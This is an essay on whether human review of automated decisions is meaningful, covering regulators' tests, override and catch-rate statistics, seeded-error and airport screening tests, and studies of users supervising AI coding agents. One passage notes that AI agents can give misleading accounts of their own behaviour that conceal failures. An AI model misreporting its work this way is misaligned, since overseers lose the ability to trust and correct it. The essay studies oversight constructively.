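Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since added the word "meaningful" to it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains that a person must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Applying the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate does not count as meaningful involvement.

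The ICO applied this test to recruitment software that scores candidates. It saw evidence that the software did more than support employers' decisions, although most employers thought that was all it did, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand.

In its main example, a manager sees a red, amber or green score for each candidate, along with the candidate's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button herself. The same hiring process can therefore be solely automated for some applicants but not others.

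This candidate-by-candidate approach reveals a problem that an average would hide. The manager may spend plenty of time per candidate on average and often disagree with the software about the green ones. She can notice a weak applicant it overrated, but almost never a strong one it underrated. A benefits reviewer who studied every large award but accepted refusals without checking them would make the same kind of mistake, and it would harm the people with most to lose.

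The ICO doesn't count the people who design the scoring, because they finish their work long before anyone applies. The British test differs on this point from the account of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who say control can come from people far from the individual decision.

Instead of adding a human reviewer, an employer can accept that its decisions are automated and apply the required safeguards, which include letting candidates contest the result. This resembles Wagner's proposal to treat quasi-automated decisions as automated ones. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% automated rejections entirely. Employers that do this would have to apply the safeguards unless they changed their process.

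### From legal words to working conditions

"Authority" and "competence" are hard to check until someone translates them into facts about a job. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, attempts this in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from March. It announced the finished guidance that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

The consultation document recommends letting reviewers consider information that the software lacks. In one example, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. To assess reviewers' competence, the document suggests asking whether they could make the decision without the software. If staff have lost that ability, the answer is no, even if they know how to use the software well. The document also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must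 train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt results uncritically.

A reviewer can have formal authority to change a decision and still be unable to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. The system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to make corrections "because the Ministry will check it". The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

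No regulator sets a minimum review time, since simple decisions need less time than complicated ones. But the AEPD shows how to recognise an impossible schedule by calculating the reading speed it requires. A person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute. The Dutch regulator regards daily targets as a possible sign that reviewers have too little time.

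The EDPS gives the strictest advice on reliance. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it says the deployer should presume that the decisions are automated and organise oversight as if the system were acting alone. It does not present this as an interpretation of the law, and the Dutch regulator likewise states that its document is not a checklist. The last two columns of the table below therefore contain advice, while the others contain legal tests or official guidance on them.

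| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | British test | Dutch advice | European supervisor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | No minimum, but a glance is too little | Enough for the decision at hand | Enough to assess and intervene |
| Information | All relevant data | Enough to interpret the output and know the system's limits | Enough to weigh up the system's recommendation | Also relevant facts that the software lacks | Whatever is needed to evaluate the decision |
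| Competence | Able to change the decision | Necessary competence and training | Able to alter the decision | Knows the subject and, broadly, how the software works | Expertise in the field and training on system failures |
| Authority | To change the decision | To override or stop the system | To alter the decision, with discretion | To overrule it without fear of punishment | To override it without fear of consequences |
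| Actual influence | Required | Must be possible | Required for each person affected | Reviewers should overrule when necessary | Oversight should improve decisions |
| Proof | A record of how much people are involved and when; evidence if a court asks | System logs | Evidence that managers don't just follow scores | Monitoring and tests of reviewers | Regular external audits |

### Capable reviewers who miss errors

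The main criticism of these rules, which concerns the bottom row of the table, is that they require a capable reviewer with real power but seldom require proof that she catches errors. The medically trained participants in the heart-sound study were free to reject the AI's recommendations, yet they accepted many wrong ones. An office could staff its review team with equally qualified people and meet most of the criteria in the table without learning that they missed so many of the AI's errors.

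Evidence that a reviewer changes decisions doesn't show that she improves them, either. Suppose that the benefits software gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and that a reviewer overturns 20 claims at random. She will correct about one error and create about 19, raising the total from 50 to about 68. Yet her record of 20 changes might impress a court more than a careful colleague's record of two. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, has argued more broadly against relying on oversight policies at all.

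There are good reasons not to make the catch rate the only legal test. Under Article 22, a claimant wants to know whether somebody considered her claim, and the reviewer's average across other claims doesn't show whether anyone did. Measuring a catch rate also requires knowing the right answers, and some hardship claims have no single right answer. Finally, a reviewer can give a claimant a fair hearing without finding any mistake by the software.

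These reasons apply less to the AI Act, which aims to reduce risks across all of a system's decisions. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, but it doesn't explicitly require them to measure how well people oversee it. A strict regulator could argue that nobody can know whether oversight is "effective" without testing it. The Commission could settle the matter in guidelines, because the 2026 regulation lists both articles among the subjects the Commission's guidelines should cover.

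Regulators have partly answered the criticism in their advice. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests tracking how often reviewers reject the software's output, giving them feedback on their accuracy, and counting complaints from the people affected. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation plants misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers object. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how uncritically people rely on the system, and presents a proposal that institutions publish the results of tests of their human oversight. The ICO criticised employers who couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on scores, but its published examples concern which applications managers read, not how many errors they caught.

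None of this advice sets a minimum catch rate, and an office that ignores it doesn't break an explicit rule. But like Uber, the office risks having to convince a court without evidence. Testing also has a risk, since monitoring can, according to the Dutch regulator, make reviewers less willing to question the software. The Polish advisers knew that the ministry could see each correction they made, but nobody seems to have warned them about the errors they didn't correct.

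## Warning signs in ordinary records

The benefits office can look for signs of weakening oversight in records it already keeps. Its case system logs when a reviewer opens a claim, which documents she reads and what she decides, and its appeals team records which refusals it reverses. Analysing these records costs little and takes none of the reviewer's time, but almost every pattern that suggests a reviewer is failing also has an innocent explanation.

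| Indicator | How to calculate it | What erosion may look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Median time from opening a claim to deciding it, separately for easy and hard claims | Hard claims take no longer than easy ones | A clearer screen, or more experience |
| Override rate | Claims that reviewers change or reject, divided by all claims they review | A steady fall | Better software |
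| Requests for evidence | Share of claims in which the reviewer opens a source document or asks for a missing one | Approvals with nothing opened | The screen now displays the relevant payslip |
| Agreement between reviewers | Share of claims on which two people, working separately, decide alike | Near-total agreement, or a sudden drop | Easy claims, or a new rule that people still read differently |
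| Backlog | Number of claims past their deadline, and how old they are | Growth, or a sudden disappearance without extra staff | A seasonal rush, or simpler claims |
| Escalations | Share of claims that reviewers refer to a specialist or supervisor | Almost none, even among odd claims | Clearer rules |
| Reversals on appeal | Share of refusals that claimants appeal, and share of those appeals that succeed | More successful appeals | Documents that the reviewer never had |

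To use review time as a warning sign, the office must define difficulty in advance, for instance by the number of income sources in a claim. Otherwise it would call a claim hard because somebody spent a long time on it. An overall average can also hide a drop in the time spent on hard claims. Suppose a fifth of claims are hard, and in January the reviewer spends two minutes on each easy claim and seven on each hard one. If by June she spends three minutes on every claim, her average is three minutes in both months, although hard claims now get less than half the time they used to.

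### What the override rate leaves open

The override rate is easy to calculate and easy to misread, because it adds the errors that the reviewer stops to the correct decisions that she wrongly overturns:

override rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Assume first that she never overturns a correct decision, so *f* is zero. Her override rate then falls from 3% to 1%.

| | Error rate (*e*) | Catch rate (*h*) | Override rate | Claims with an uncaught error |
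|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4% | 75% | 3% | 1% |
| Later, if the software has improved | 1.3% | 75% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Later, if she has stopped paying attention | 4% | 25% | 1% | 3% |

Her manager sees 1% either way, but in 1,000 claims, about three errors get past her if the software has improved, and 30 if she has stopped paying attention.

False overrides can hide the decline completely. If she catches only 25% of errors but also overturns 2% of correct decisions, her override rate stays at about 3%.

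The office needs another measurement to tell these explanations apart. An experienced caseworker could recheck 500 of the software's proposals. They would find about 20 errors if the error rate were still 4%, or about seven if it had fallen to 1.3%. The office could also estimate the catch rate by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real claims.

The approval rate also depends on what people have to approve. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject far more of its plans than of its requests to run commands. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for these requests at 93%, while Anthropic reported 97% in August 2026. If both figures count the same thing, the rejection rate in Anthropic's report is less than half the other. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have looked less closely. The requests may also have changed,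 as more users wrote rules that let some commands run without approval.

Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents and objects that people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A high override rate would make these judges look independent. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want many overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

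### Officials who rarely disagree

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics indicating that staff at Polish job centres changed just under one in 100 of the software's profiles of unemployed people. Yet in an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Staff feared repercussions and mostly lacked the time to consider each profile.

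The 1% figure also leaves out some of the judgement that staff used. They had to match a person's answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 options, and that choice could affect the profile before there was a result to override. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that such profiling inherently involves interpretation and judgement. In many areas the software effectively decided, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person's expectations.

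Prison staff in Catalonia use a risk score called RisCanvi when considering matters such as temporary leave and parole. About 100 of them are validators, who decide whether the risk level fits the information colleagues entered. An official told AlgorithmWatch, for its article *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, that the validators agree with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". He added that the score guides decisions but doesn't determine them.

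There are good reasons for some of this agreement. The score already includes the judgement of the validators' colleagues, who interview the prisoners and enter the risk factors. The researcher Carlos Castillo Ocaranza reports that the tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If the validators routinely deferred to it, their ratings would therefore probably be more lenient.

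Dribia Data Research's audit, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), found that the score often missed the people it was supposed to identify. Between 40% and 100% of those who went on to do what it was meant to predict had been rated below "high", depending on the type of risk and the version of the test. This was partly deliberate, because the cut-offs keep false alarms low. A "medium" rating also counts as a miss in these figures.

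The longer version of the test missed 72% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently. About 7% of the released prisoners in the audit's data did so, which means the missed ones would make up roughly 5% of the total. Validators disagree with the algorithm about as often, so they could have corrected nearly all of these misses or none, with the same agreement rate. To find out, the prison service would have to compare each changed rating with what the prisoner later did. The auditors recommended that it start recording such outcomes systematically.

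Spanish police use another system, VioGén, to estimate whether a man reported for abusing a woman will attack her again. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) cites a 2022 audit that found officers had changed only about 5% of VioGén's ratings. Martínez Cristóbal attributes this to overwork and to a rule that officers must justify each change in writing. But officers could only raise ratings. If 10% of ratings were wrong and half of those were too high, an officer who made every correction the rules allowed would also have changed 5%. The written justifications are better evidence of pressure than the 5% figure.

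### Reviews that last a second

Very short review times are harder to explain away. Over two months in 2022, doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, found the figures in company documents. The doctors used a system called PxDx, which let them reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file, so they sought no further evidence.

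Cigna's doctors rejected 300,000 claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each, or 100 hours in total. At four minutes each, the rejections would have taken 20,000 hours. Doctors could sign rejections in batches, so the average doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for a second. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said, "We literally click and submit." The doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50.

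Members of Cigna's health plans sued in California, arguing that state rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna replied that it uses technology to verify the codes that describe treatments on a bill. This could be a fair defence of the software, since a computer can instantly check whether a code appears on a list, and a doctor would add nothing if that were the only question. But it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature was for. The review times are strong evidence that no doctor considered these cases individually, but they don't show how many of the rejections were wrong.

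### What appeals leave out

A congressional committee noted that people in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run form of American public health insurance, appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to ProPublica. These refusals are separate from the PxDx rejections, so the appeals can't show whether PxDx was accurate.

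Even for the refusals they do cover, the figures leave the error rate very uncertain. Patients appealed one-fifth of the refusals and Cigna reversed 80% of those, so it reversed at least 16% of the total. Nobody tested the four-fifths that patients didn't appeal, so the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 16%, if all of those were sound, to 96%, if none were. A reversal may also reflect a new letter from the patient's doctor rather than a mistake by the first reviewer.

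Appeals can also be so rare that they provide almost no evidence. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. A patient still waiting for an operation has more reason to appeal than one with a small bill, and most explanations of denials were vague. Catalan prisoners would find it very difficult to appeal against a RisCanvi score because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker, so an absence of appeals there is weak evidence about the score.

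The benefits office could get a less distorted estimate by reopening a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If caseworkers reversed 10% of those as well, the office would know that not all the claimants who didn't appeal were satisfied.

### Agreement, delay and escalation

Reviewers may agree with one another simply because they approve nearly everything. Suppose that two reviewers each approve 97% of claims, choosing at random. They will still agree on 94% of claims, since 0.97² + 0.03² is about 0.94. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

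κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the agreement they observe and *p*ₑ is the agreement they would expect by chance. For the random reviewers, kappa is zero. If they agreed on 98% of claims, it would be about 0.66. But a high kappa doesn't prove that they are right, because both may be copying the same recommendation. Comparing their decisions is more informative if the second reviewer hasn't seen the software's answer.

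Backlogs can mean that oversight isn't happening at all. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that of 7,302 Catalan prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid risk assessment at the time, either because staff had never done one or because it had expired after six months. Staff therefore often had no current score to agree or disagree with. The figure doesn't show that the missing assessments led to violence, since we would also need to know how many peaceful prisoners had no valid assessment.

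A low number of escalations may hide cases that someone should have referred. In October 2023, a prisoner at Mas d'Enric in Catalonia punched another inmate. The prison's treatment board did not consider the incident critical and did not reassess him, according to Catalan News' *Mas d'Enric prison broke recidivism protocol for inmate who killed staff member*. Staff had assessed him 14 times since 2016, most recently that July. The following March, he killed a prison cook. A new assessment might not have rated him dangerous or prevented the killing, but the prison could have searched its records for assaults with no later reassessment. The benefits office could similarly search for claims that no reviewer referred to a specialist despite contradictory income records.

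### Approving more and interrupting more

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its AI agents. New users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

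Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, especially since Anthropic's paid testers caught so few dangerous commands when they had to approve each command. Users who stop approving each action may therefore lose little protection.

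The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. New users can refuse a command when the agent asks for approval, without having to interrupt it, so experienced users may not be intervening more often overall. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which the agent makes more mistakes. People who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions. Because the product asks for approval of every action by default, part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their taste, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study.

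Many interruptions also had little to do with catching dangerous actions. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. This suggests that users were following the work, but a user who notices that an agent is slow may still miss that it is about to delete the wrong file.

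On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. A user who waits for these questions relies on the agent to recognise when it is unsure. Among developers using Anthropic's models through its public interface, 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Complex tasks involve more steps, so it may be impractical for people to approve each step, but mistakes are also harder to spot.

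The study's results fit a change in how users supervise better than a simple loss of attention. They don't show that the new way catches more mistakes. To test that, Anthropic would have to plant dangerous actions in sessions that run without approvals and count how many users stop them in time.

### Who can answer for a decision

The office can also use its records to check accountability. Each month it could draw 50 refusals at random, find the person named on each, and ask:

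- Can she explain the decision from the file, without just repeating the reason on the screen?
- Did she have the authority and the system access to stop it at the time?
- Has she ever stopped one, and did she suffer for it?

The indicator is the share of refusals for which one person can explain the decision, could have stopped it, and has stopped a similar one before. If an engineer can explain a refusal, the head of the office could have stopped it, and a retired colleague once stopped a similar one, the three conditions are met by different people and nobody can answer for the decision. A reviewer who meets none of the conditions but whose name is on the refusal is in a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for a decision she didn't control.

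A reviewer can fail these checks for innocent reasons too. She may have forgotten a claim from three weeks ago, so she should have the file in front of her when she is asked about it. A new reviewer may not yet have met a refusal she ought to stop, so the office can look at what happened to colleagues who have. A reviewer may also give a fluent explanation that she has just made up, but the office can at least check the log to see whether she opened the payslips she mentions.

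The RisCanvi audit shows how hard it can be to get an explanation. The auditors found that the software had no documentation and that answering any question about it depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. For one type of risk, the cut-off for a "high" rating was 3.20 in the written description of the model but 0.97 in the code that prisons were using. Even an official who had studied the description carefully would have explained the rating wrongly.

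Penalties for dissent may be informal. Martínez Cristóbal argues that officials who contradict the software must justify it and take the blame alone if it ends badly, while those who follow the software can blame the protocol for any harm. The paper relies mostly on legal and sociological writing and does not measure how often this happens. An employer could check for such penalties by comparing the appraisals and promotions of reviewers who often disagree with the software and reviewers who rarely do, after adjusting for how often each was right.

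### Surveillance and gaming

Most of these indicators require an employer to watch people at work. People who know what an indicator measures can also change the figures without improving the review. If the office sets a minimum review time, a reviewer can leave a claim open while she does something else. If it counts opened payslips, she can open them without reading them. Reviewers may do this without bad faith, since someone with 600 claims to clear may have no other way to meet both a speed target and a thoroughness target.

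A minimum override rate is worse, because it harms claimants. Suppose the office requires reviewers to override 3% of the software's decisions, and the software's error rate has fallen to 1%. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors will correct seven or eight decisions in 1,000. To reach her target, she must also overturn about 22 correct decisions.

The people a system assesses can also game it. After a court case, the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation published the job centres' questions and scoring rules. This helped unemployed people understand their profiles, and AlgorithmWatch reports that it also let some of them influence the result. If an office's override rate had then fallen, the office might have credited the software when the actual cause was that applicants had learned which answers to give.

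The office can reduce gaming by using the indicators to decide where to look and keeping them out of decisions about pay and discipline. It could tell reviewers what it records, follow trends for the whole team, and recheck a sample of claims when several indicators change together. If override rates, requests for evidence and time spent on hard claims all fall while rechecks find as many software errors as before, innocent explanations are much less likely.

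Team figures protect individual reviewers but can hide a change in one person's work. If one of eight reviewers stops reading claims altogether, a team override rate of 3% falls only to about 2.6%, which looks like normal monthly variation. The office therefore needs some individual figures. It could show them to the reviewer first and ask what has changed, since she may know at once whether the claims got easier or she stopped opening the payslips.

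## Testing reviewers and procedures directly

The override rate at the benefits office may fall because the software has improved or because reviewers have stopped looking. The office can find out which by giving reviewers some claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. For example, it could take a closed claim, change the names, count holiday pay as regular pay so that the proposed refusal is wrong, and put the claim into the ordinary queue. The share of these seeded errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of their catch rate.

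Anthropic used the same method when it planted a dangerous command in its paid testers' sessions. Because each session had only one planted command, Anthropic learned a good deal about the group but very little about any one tester. Airports have much more experience testing the same people repeatedly.

### False weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, which they almost never find. With threat image projection, software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report that airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the weapon was a projection. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the false image,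 so the test can't hide a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe how a message appears after a set time if she misses a projection. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many projections must take extra training.

Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the projected weapons also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in TIP score. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. TIP scores are therefore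 better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

Some of the projected images are too easy to spot because they look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic because the weapon sat at an odd angle, seemed to pass through another object, or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They found 65% of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of images with bags.

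These flaws may matter less than they seem to. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) asked 83 other screeners to search the same images. Weapons that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find than the rest. Weapons at odd angles were easier to find, but removing this flaw would raise the share of missed images only from 11.7% to 12.8%. That estimate doesn't cover weapons in implausible hiding places.

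Projected images can also reveal when attention fails, because they appear throughout a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study that used them to show that screeners' detection declined after ten minutes when workload was high.

The American authorities had trouble learning from their tests. Grover (2016), in *TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness*, told the Senate that some airports had not reported their TIP results to the TSA, the agency responsible for airport security. The GAO, the congressional watchdog for which Grover worked, blamed incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. Airport staff also ran covert tests, but an outside contractor's results indicated that these had probably overstated screeners' performance. TSA officials had already suspected that staff were not keeping the tests secret. According to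 the GAO report that Defense Daily quotes, inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses from covert tests to a new TSA process since 2015, but by September 2018 the TSA had formally resolved none of them through that process.

### Planting errors in office work

The benefits office could copy much of the airports' procedure. It would tell reviewers that some claims are tests, but not which ones. The case system would block the payment and the letter for every test claim, whatever the reviewer decided, so that no real claimant could lose money. After each decision on a test claim, the system would show the reviewer what the mistake was and whether she had caught it. Someone outside the review team should write and place the test claims, since colleagues might warn each other.

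Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who gets immediate feedback that a bag contains no projected weapon may assume the bag is safe. A reviewer might relax in the same way if she learned that a claim was real while she could still change her decision. The office should therefore reveal seeded claims only after the reviewer's decision is final, and never label a pending claim as real.

Someone also has to check that each seeded error really is an error. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can detect flaws in machine-learning experiments, has people check the planted flaws first. They see the original design and the altered one side by side, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder one or answer "Unclear". They then learn what the flaw is and judge it valid, ambiguous or invalid. Two experienced caseworkers could do the same with an original claim and its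 altered copy. If they disagreed about whether the change mattered, the office would drop the claim from the test.

Some planted mistakes should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. People may miss different kinds of errors. But if a landlord's letter is missing from a file, nothing on the reviewer's screen looks wrong, so a test with only wrong figures could overestimate how well she protects claimants.

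Litvak also doesn't know whether the planted errors resemble the mix of errors in real papers. The benefits office could reduce this problem by basing its seeded claims on mistakes it found through appeals and rechecks, but it would still miss kinds of mistake nobody has discovered.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. If the software gets 1% of claims wrong and planted errors make up another 2% of the queue, the share of wrong claims that a reviewer sees roughly triples. Airports do this deliberately to counter the low-prevalence effect. But the office will then be measuring her catch rate under conditions that help her, and the rate may drop if the office stops planting errors.

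### Less able or less willing

A reviewer could catch every seeded error by rejecting every claim, so the office needs to measure her false-override rate as well as her catch rate. It can do this by adding claims that it knows are correct. The system that Buser and colleagues studied did not measure false alarms. It recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, many of which contained forbidden liquids or broke other rules.

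With both rates, *h* and *f*, the office can use signal detection theory to separate her ability from her willingness to object. Her ability is again her sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*). Her willingness depends on her threshold for objecting, which the theory calls the criterion:

*c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)].

If *c* is zero, she misses wrong claims as often as she overturns correct ones. A higher *c* means she is more reluctant to object.

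| | *h* | *f* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| June | 40% | 1% | 2.1 | 1.3 |

By this calculation, the reviewer can tell right claims from wrong ones almost as well in June as in January, but she has become far less willing to object. A course on reading payslips would probably not help her. Her manager would do better to ask what now discourages her from objecting, such as a new rule that she must justify every rejection in writing.

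*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who oversee AI, and covers both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Unfair outputs are harder to use in a test because people must first agree on which ones are unfair.

However, *d′* can mislead. It assumes that wrong claims vary as much in how suspicious they look as correct claims do. In practice, they may vary more, because some mistakes are glaring and others are subtle. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested the assumption by instructing 31 screeners to object more readily in some parts of a test than in others. The instruction should not have changed their ability to recognise weapons, but *d′* fell when they objected more readily. Another measure stayed constant:

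*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*h*) − *s* *z*(*f*)],

where *s* is how much harmless bags vary in apparent suspiciousness, divided by how much bags with weapons do. The constant result used an *s* of 0.6. A second experiment with 124 screeners produced an estimate of 0.5, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend always calculating *d*ₐ with that value as well as *d′*.

If *s* is also 0.5 for benefit claims, the reviewer's sensitivity fell from 1.70 to 1.15. If she had only become more reluctant, she would have caught about 57% of wrong claims in June, but she caught 40%. She has clearly become more reluctant, but she may also have become worse at recognising mistakes. The office could estimate *s* for its own claims by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision. Until then, it shouldn't rule out a loss of ability just because *d′* has hardly changed.

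### How many tests are enough

Suppose the reviewer's 70% catch rate in January came from catching 14 of 20 seeded errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%, so she might miss anywhere from half of all errors to one in seven. If she catches 8 of 20 in June, the interval runs from about 22% to 61%. Even a fall from 70% to 40% could therefore just about be chance. Likewise, if she wrongly overturns five of 100 correct claims in January and one of 100 in June, the fall in her false-override rate could easily be luck.

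To measure a catch rate of about 70% to within five percentage points, the office needs around 320 seeded errors. If it adds 12 a day to its queue and divides them among eight reviewers, it can report a team figure every 27 working days, or about once a month. Each reviewer will see only one or two a day, so an equally precise figure for one person would take more than 200 working days, most of a year.

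An employer who wants to compare people also has to know how reliable their scores are, meaning what share of the differences in scores reflects real differences between people rather than luck. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the average screener caught fewer than 90% of them. That is enough for comparing groups, but for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory training, they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9.

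The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises with more tests. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its new reliability is

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many tests. At the airport, reaching 0.9 would have required 357 images per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, which was more than any screener saw in that period. The number rose because most screeners were by then catching nearly all the images, which left few differences between them to measure. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had come to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

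### Asking what is happening

A reviewer can reject a wrong output without understanding what has gone wrong. In the heart-sound trial, physicians caught more than half of the AI's errors in the last block, but few realised that the system was failing. A test based only on seeded errors would have missed this.

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests understanding directly. The researcher stops a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation. The answers are then easy to mark, because the simulator has recorded what was actually happening. The questions cover Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. For a half-finished benefit claim, the office might ask:

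- Which documents has the software requested, and which have arrived?
- Why is the earnings figure provisional?
- What will the software do next if nobody intervenes?

The same method could work for people who supervise AI agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these supervisors need to keep track of an agent's goals, its current state and what it has already done. The tester should check their answers against the system's logs rather than the agent's own summary, because agents can give misleading accounts of their behaviour, including ones that conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues add that some questions, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, may be impossible to answer in practice, so the test should include only questions that can be answered from the logs.

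Pausing the task to ask questions detects a person's loss of understanding before it leads to an accident. It can't show whether she would act on what she knows. It also tests her memory, which may be unfair to a reviewer who can look up a claim in the file. For her, the tester could leave the screen on and measure how long she takes to find the answer. If the questions are always the same, people will learn to watch for those facts and neglect others.

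### Working without the software

The office can test for skill decay by giving reviewers a sample of claims without the software's recommendation and comparing their decisions with those of an expert panel. The sample should include plain claims as well as difficult ones, since reviewers who normally see only difficult claims may have lost their sense of what is normal. Using claims of known difficulty also avoids a problem in the Polish colonoscopy study, where the doctors saw different patients before and after the software arrived.

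Testing reviewers without the AI misses deference. In the heart-sound trial, physicians' unaided answers held up while their final answers became much worse. A hospital that tested only unaided performance would have concluded that nothing was wrong. It would have found the problem by also testing physicians with the AI's recommendations on the screen.

The sampling problem applies here too. If a reviewer gets 16 of 20 claims right one year and 14 the next, the office has learned almost nothing about her skill, though the claims she got wrong may still show what she has forgotten. The team's combined result would be more useful for deciding whether everyone needs practice.

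### Timing a stop

Some failures affect thousands of cases at once, too many to correct one by one. In a stop drill, the organisation introduces a fault into a safe copy of the system and measures how long people take to stop that copy. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with empirical tests of oversight in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor with a checklist confirms that a stop button exists, whereas an empirical test would examine whether people detect problems and intervene when they should. They favour some combination of the two, because experiments are expensive and their results may not apply in another workplace.

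Suppose that the benefits office simulates a fault that pays every claimant twice.

| Time | What happens in the drill |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The software begins to approve duplicate payments |
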